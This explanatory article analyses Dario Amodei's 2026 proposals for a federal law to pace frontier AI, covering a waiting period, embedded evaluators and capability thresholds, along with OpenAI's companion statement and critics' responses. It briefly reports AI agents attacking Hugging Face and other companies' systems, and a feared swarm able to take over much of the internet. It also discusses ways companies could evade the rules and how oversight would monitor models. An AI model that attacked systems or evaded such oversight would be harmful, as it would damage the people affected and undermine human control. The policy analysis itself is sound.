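On 12 September, Dario Amodei argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that the slowdown should start immediately. His first reason was that AI had been improving much faster since the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. His second was the attack on Hugging Face. He thought that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with the same motives could take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

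The claim about speed is hard to check. The Epoch Capabilities Index shows no sharp acceleration up to September. METR, after gaining access to Anthropic, reported in November that the company's progress had nearly doubled in a year, mostly through the use of its own AI. But according to Diario TI, Anthropic withheld much of the evidence from publication for commercial reasons.

Amodei proposed three steps. Each company would give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and their governments would seek agreements with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed only to the first step.

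Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" and promised to match the commitment on evaluators. Elon Musk posted "Dario is right", ANI reported. Mark Zuckerberg implied that the industry did not need a general slowdown and pointed to Meta's delay of one of its models, according to ETV Bharat. President Trump has cited the risk that China will catch up to argue for lighter rules, InfoCom reports. Beijing agreed later in September to hold talks on AI with Washington, but the two governments announced no plan to slow AI development.

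Executives agreed, but this had little visible effect on their products. The Tribune's *Human control must set limits on superintelligence, says OpenAIs Sam Altman* cites a Washington Post report that OpenAI and Anthropic had kept releasing more advanced models. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after Amodei's essay.

### What the law would require

Amodei's second essay, published on 30 November, contains five principles for a federal law that would apply only to frontier companies. Four of them extend measures that the safety community already favored, while the other, a waiting period, is largely new.

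**Risk assessment.** Companies would have to assess alignment, monitoring and security whenever they began training a frontier model or using it internally, and would have to report serious incidents. Anthropic had previously asked for assessments of commercially released models. The wider duty would cover a company that uses its best model only internally. Zvi Mowshowitz, writing on thezvi, supports this but doubts that legislators can specify a report that a reluctant company couldn't game, even with an independent audit.

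Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test models for severe dangers, as in the framework Anthropic published in June. They would also test how well companies protected their models and algorithms from theft. Regulators could block training and internal use as well as release, whereas the June framework dealt mainly with release.

The value of this power depends on what counts as an unacceptable risk. In October Politico obtained a confidential draft bill from Anthropic. According to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion*, the government could have blocked a model only if it threatened more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. California's vetoed SB 1047 set its damage threshold at $500 million. The draft would also have overridden state laws, whereas in the essay Amodei wants states to be free to go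 further. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI said that Anthropic lobbied for minimal oversight, whatever its essays proposed. The company may have changed its mind between October and November, but its lobbyists' support for a bill would be better evidence of that than an essay.

**Embedded evaluators** are outsiders, such as METR's staff, who work inside an AI company and can examine both its training process and its finished models. They verify that the company keeps its promises and report incidents. The arrangement is modeled on banking, where regulators sometimes station supervisors alongside a bank's employees.

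Anthropic and OpenAI have given evaluators access, but Mowshowitz says neither has let them see everything an employee can, because both have trade secrets to protect. Separately, Anthropic kept some evidence out of METR's public findings for a similar reason. A bank can't withhold records from its supervisor on those grounds, because the law gives supervisors access and requires them to keep the information confidential. Like bank law, Amodei's proposal would make access compulsory, which could solve much of this problem if the law defined that access precisely.

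**Pacing through capability thresholds.** A qualified agency would decide how capable a model may become before its developer must show better safeguards, and could stop training or use of models above that level. This resembles a company's scaling policy, except that the agency would set the threshold and decide whether a model has reached it. The agency would need tests good enough to defend in court, but Anthropic struggled to interpret its own tests in 2026.

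### How the waiting period would work

Under the remaining principle, a company could not use a frontier model with "significantly greater capabilities" to improve future frontier models for the first 60 to 90 days, and an agency could extend the wait substantially. Amodei wants to prevent "full" recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds its successor without human involvement or understanding. He does not object to AI writing code or filtering data for its developers.

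The wait is meant to limit the feedback loop in AI research. A new model can't contribute to that research until people have had 60 days to study it. Amodei compares this to a control rod, which absorbs neutrons in a reactor so that the chain reaction can't run away.

A 60-day wait before using a new model for research delays progress by less than 60 days, because research continues with the previous model. Suppose each model does research 1.5 times as fast as the one before. The old model then does in 60 days what the new one would have done in 40, so each wait delays research by 20 days, or 120 days over six generations. If each model were three times as fast as the last, each wait would delay research by 40 days, or 240 days over six generations. The rule therefore slows progress most when the jumps between models are largest, which is when people most need time to study them.

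Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, tested the idea with the AI Futures Project's latest model of how AI could speed up its own development. In that model, a 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by 126 days and a 14-day wait by 37, both less than the "extra year or two" Amodei had hoped for in September. In the six-generation example with models 1.5 times as fast, a one-year delay would require a wait of about six months. The result depends on the AI Futures Project's assumptions, but the reason for it doesn't, because the old model keeps working during the wait whatever those assumptions are.

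Companies could also evade the rule. A developer could improve a model in many small steps, none of them "significantly" greater than the last, or put a model to work before its training officially ended. Safety research is exempt, but an experiment that makes a model easier to control can often make it more useful too. Embedded evaluators who could read a model's activity logs would catch crude violations, but they would find it harder to decide whether a project on, say, more reliable reasoning counted as safety work.

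### Anthropic's delay

Anthropic has started a 14-day version of the wait as an experiment. It also moved pretraining, the main training run, of its next frontier model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Amodei said that no incident had prompted this and that the company would extend the delay if it was not satisfied by January. In the meantime:

- dozens of technical staff moved to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and more than 100 others, including leaders of capabilities work, were due to join them;
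- the company fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems, and built tightly restricted computing clusters to make its model weights harder to steal;
- it held back the full internal use of one frontier model and paused the general release of new ones, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*.

Amodei justifies acting alone with what he calls a "race to the top". He asks recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices attracted them, and says those companies then become more interested in adopting the practice. This mechanism works for practices that help with hiring, but it is less convincing for a delay, since rivals gain from not copying it.

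Outsiders can't verify the delay because, as Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out, nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date, and the company alone decides when its safety work is good enough. In October, before its shares began trading on 19 November, Anthropic told investors in a filing about a delay of more than a month. The post accepts that there probably was some delay, because a false statement in such a filing carries legal risk.

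### OpenAI's statement of the same day

Hours after Amodei's essay, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They proposed limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence, even if it is perfectly aligned, because people may be unable to control something far beyond their understanding. The limits could rise as safety methods and human abilities improve. Developers would have to show that they had adequate safeguards before passing each capability threshold. At the first threshold, the main question would be whether people could still monitor what a model was doing.

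OpenAI wants to base the thresholds largely on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next word. A model with a perplexity of 20 is as uncertain, on average, as someone choosing among 20 equally likely words, so a lower score is better. Perplexity is another way of expressing the loss that scaling laws predict from training compute. According to Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*, Pachocki admitted that perplexity misses gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning (a weakness it shares with compute thresholds) and is hard to compare between companies. OpenAI calculates its published figures from its own internal code, so nobody else can check them.

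Altman and Brockman gave governments no specific role and did not say who would check compliance. Their best argument for shared standards came from OpenAI's pause in September, when it stopped work on its strongest models without knowing whether other companies were being as careful. In Katja Grace's 2022 game, the best choice was to do whatever the rival did, which a company can't do if it can't see what its rival is doing.

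### Antitrust, China and the incumbents

Competitors who agree to hold back a product may break antitrust law, even if they do so for a good cause. Amodei acknowledged in September that some forms of coordination would be "legally challenging" without government support. OpenAI's plan for companies to agree on standards carries more antitrust risk than a statute would, because a company that obeys a statute isn't making a deal with its rivals.

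Amodei answers the argument about China by proposing tighter chip controls to protect the American lead. He thinks American companies sometimes lead by 6 to 12 months. A delay of 126 days would fit within that lead, but the year or two he hoped for would probably use it up. A delay that long would require China to slow down too, and nobody yet has a way to verify that it has.

Startup founders repeated the old complaint that regulation favors incumbents. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, argued that regulating frontier developers would let those with the most lawyers write the rules and shut others out, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Exempting smaller companies partly answers this objection. He also objected that Amodei wrote at length about aligning AI but didn't discuss aligning the officials who could switch it off. The June framework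 included safeguards against political favoritism, but a regulator that can stop training has far more power to abuse than one that can only delay a sale.

### The case for stopping

Some critics consider the proposals much too weak. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) compares AI development to driving in thick fog somewhere near the Grand Canyon. He thinks the driver should stop, but that Amodei is offering to slow from 90 kilometers an hour to 85. Häggström assumed six more generations of models before people lose control, with no progress during each 14-day wait, and calculated that Anthropic's rule would delay the loss of control by 84 days. Gould and Bostock's figure of 37 days suggests that this is an overestimate.

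Häggström wants Anthropic to stop regardless of what its rivals do, a position known as SURA, for "stop unilaterally and raise awareness". Scott Alexander argued against it in November, and Mowshowitz and Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, replied in its defense. In Congress, Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill that would permanently outlaw superintelligent AI, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*.

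In his second essay, Amodei calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". He does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first, he expects the technology to bring great benefits, and he believes that careful developers can make the risks very small. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. Mowshowitz notes that Amodei doesn't explain why he believes the risks can be made so small or how he would find out that he was wrong. The fear about authoritarian states would disappear if every country stopped together, so Mowshowitz wants Amodei to say whether he would support a pause that included everyone. If he would not, his real disagreement with Häggström is over whether anyone knows how to build superintelligence safely.

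### What changed since the pause letter

| | Pause letter, March 2023 | Amodei's proposed law, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who asks | A campaign group, academics and technologists, with very few staff of the leading developers | The head of a leading developer, after more than 1,300 employees had asked for tools to slow AI |
| Evidence | GPT-4's abilities and the pace of competition | Agents that attacked real companies, and AI that does a growing share of AI research |
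| Enforcement | Voluntary, with a government moratorium if companies refused | A legal duty, with evaluators inside companies and an agency that can block a model |
| What it would stop | All training of models stronger than GPT-4, for at least six months | Research by a much stronger new model for 60 to 90 days, and models whose safeguards lag behind their abilities |

Amodei thinks a slowdown made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn from them how a dangerous one might behave. He compares studying them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. This is a reasonable point about alignment research. But his own plan also depends on trained evaluators, a competent agency and ways to verify compliance in China, and people could have used extra time in 2023 to work on all three.

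Before 2026, OpenAI's leaders had suggested a yearly cap on growth in frontier capability, in May 2023, and scaling policies had tied further training to safeguards. The 2026 proposals added a limit on how a company uses a model in its own research. They also gained powerful supporters whose companies had seen their agents break into other people's systems. This support has not yet produced a law. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, described a "chilly reception" for Amodei's proposals outside Anthropic. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, expected better prospects when Democrats take control of Congress in January, though Trump could still veto whatever they pass.
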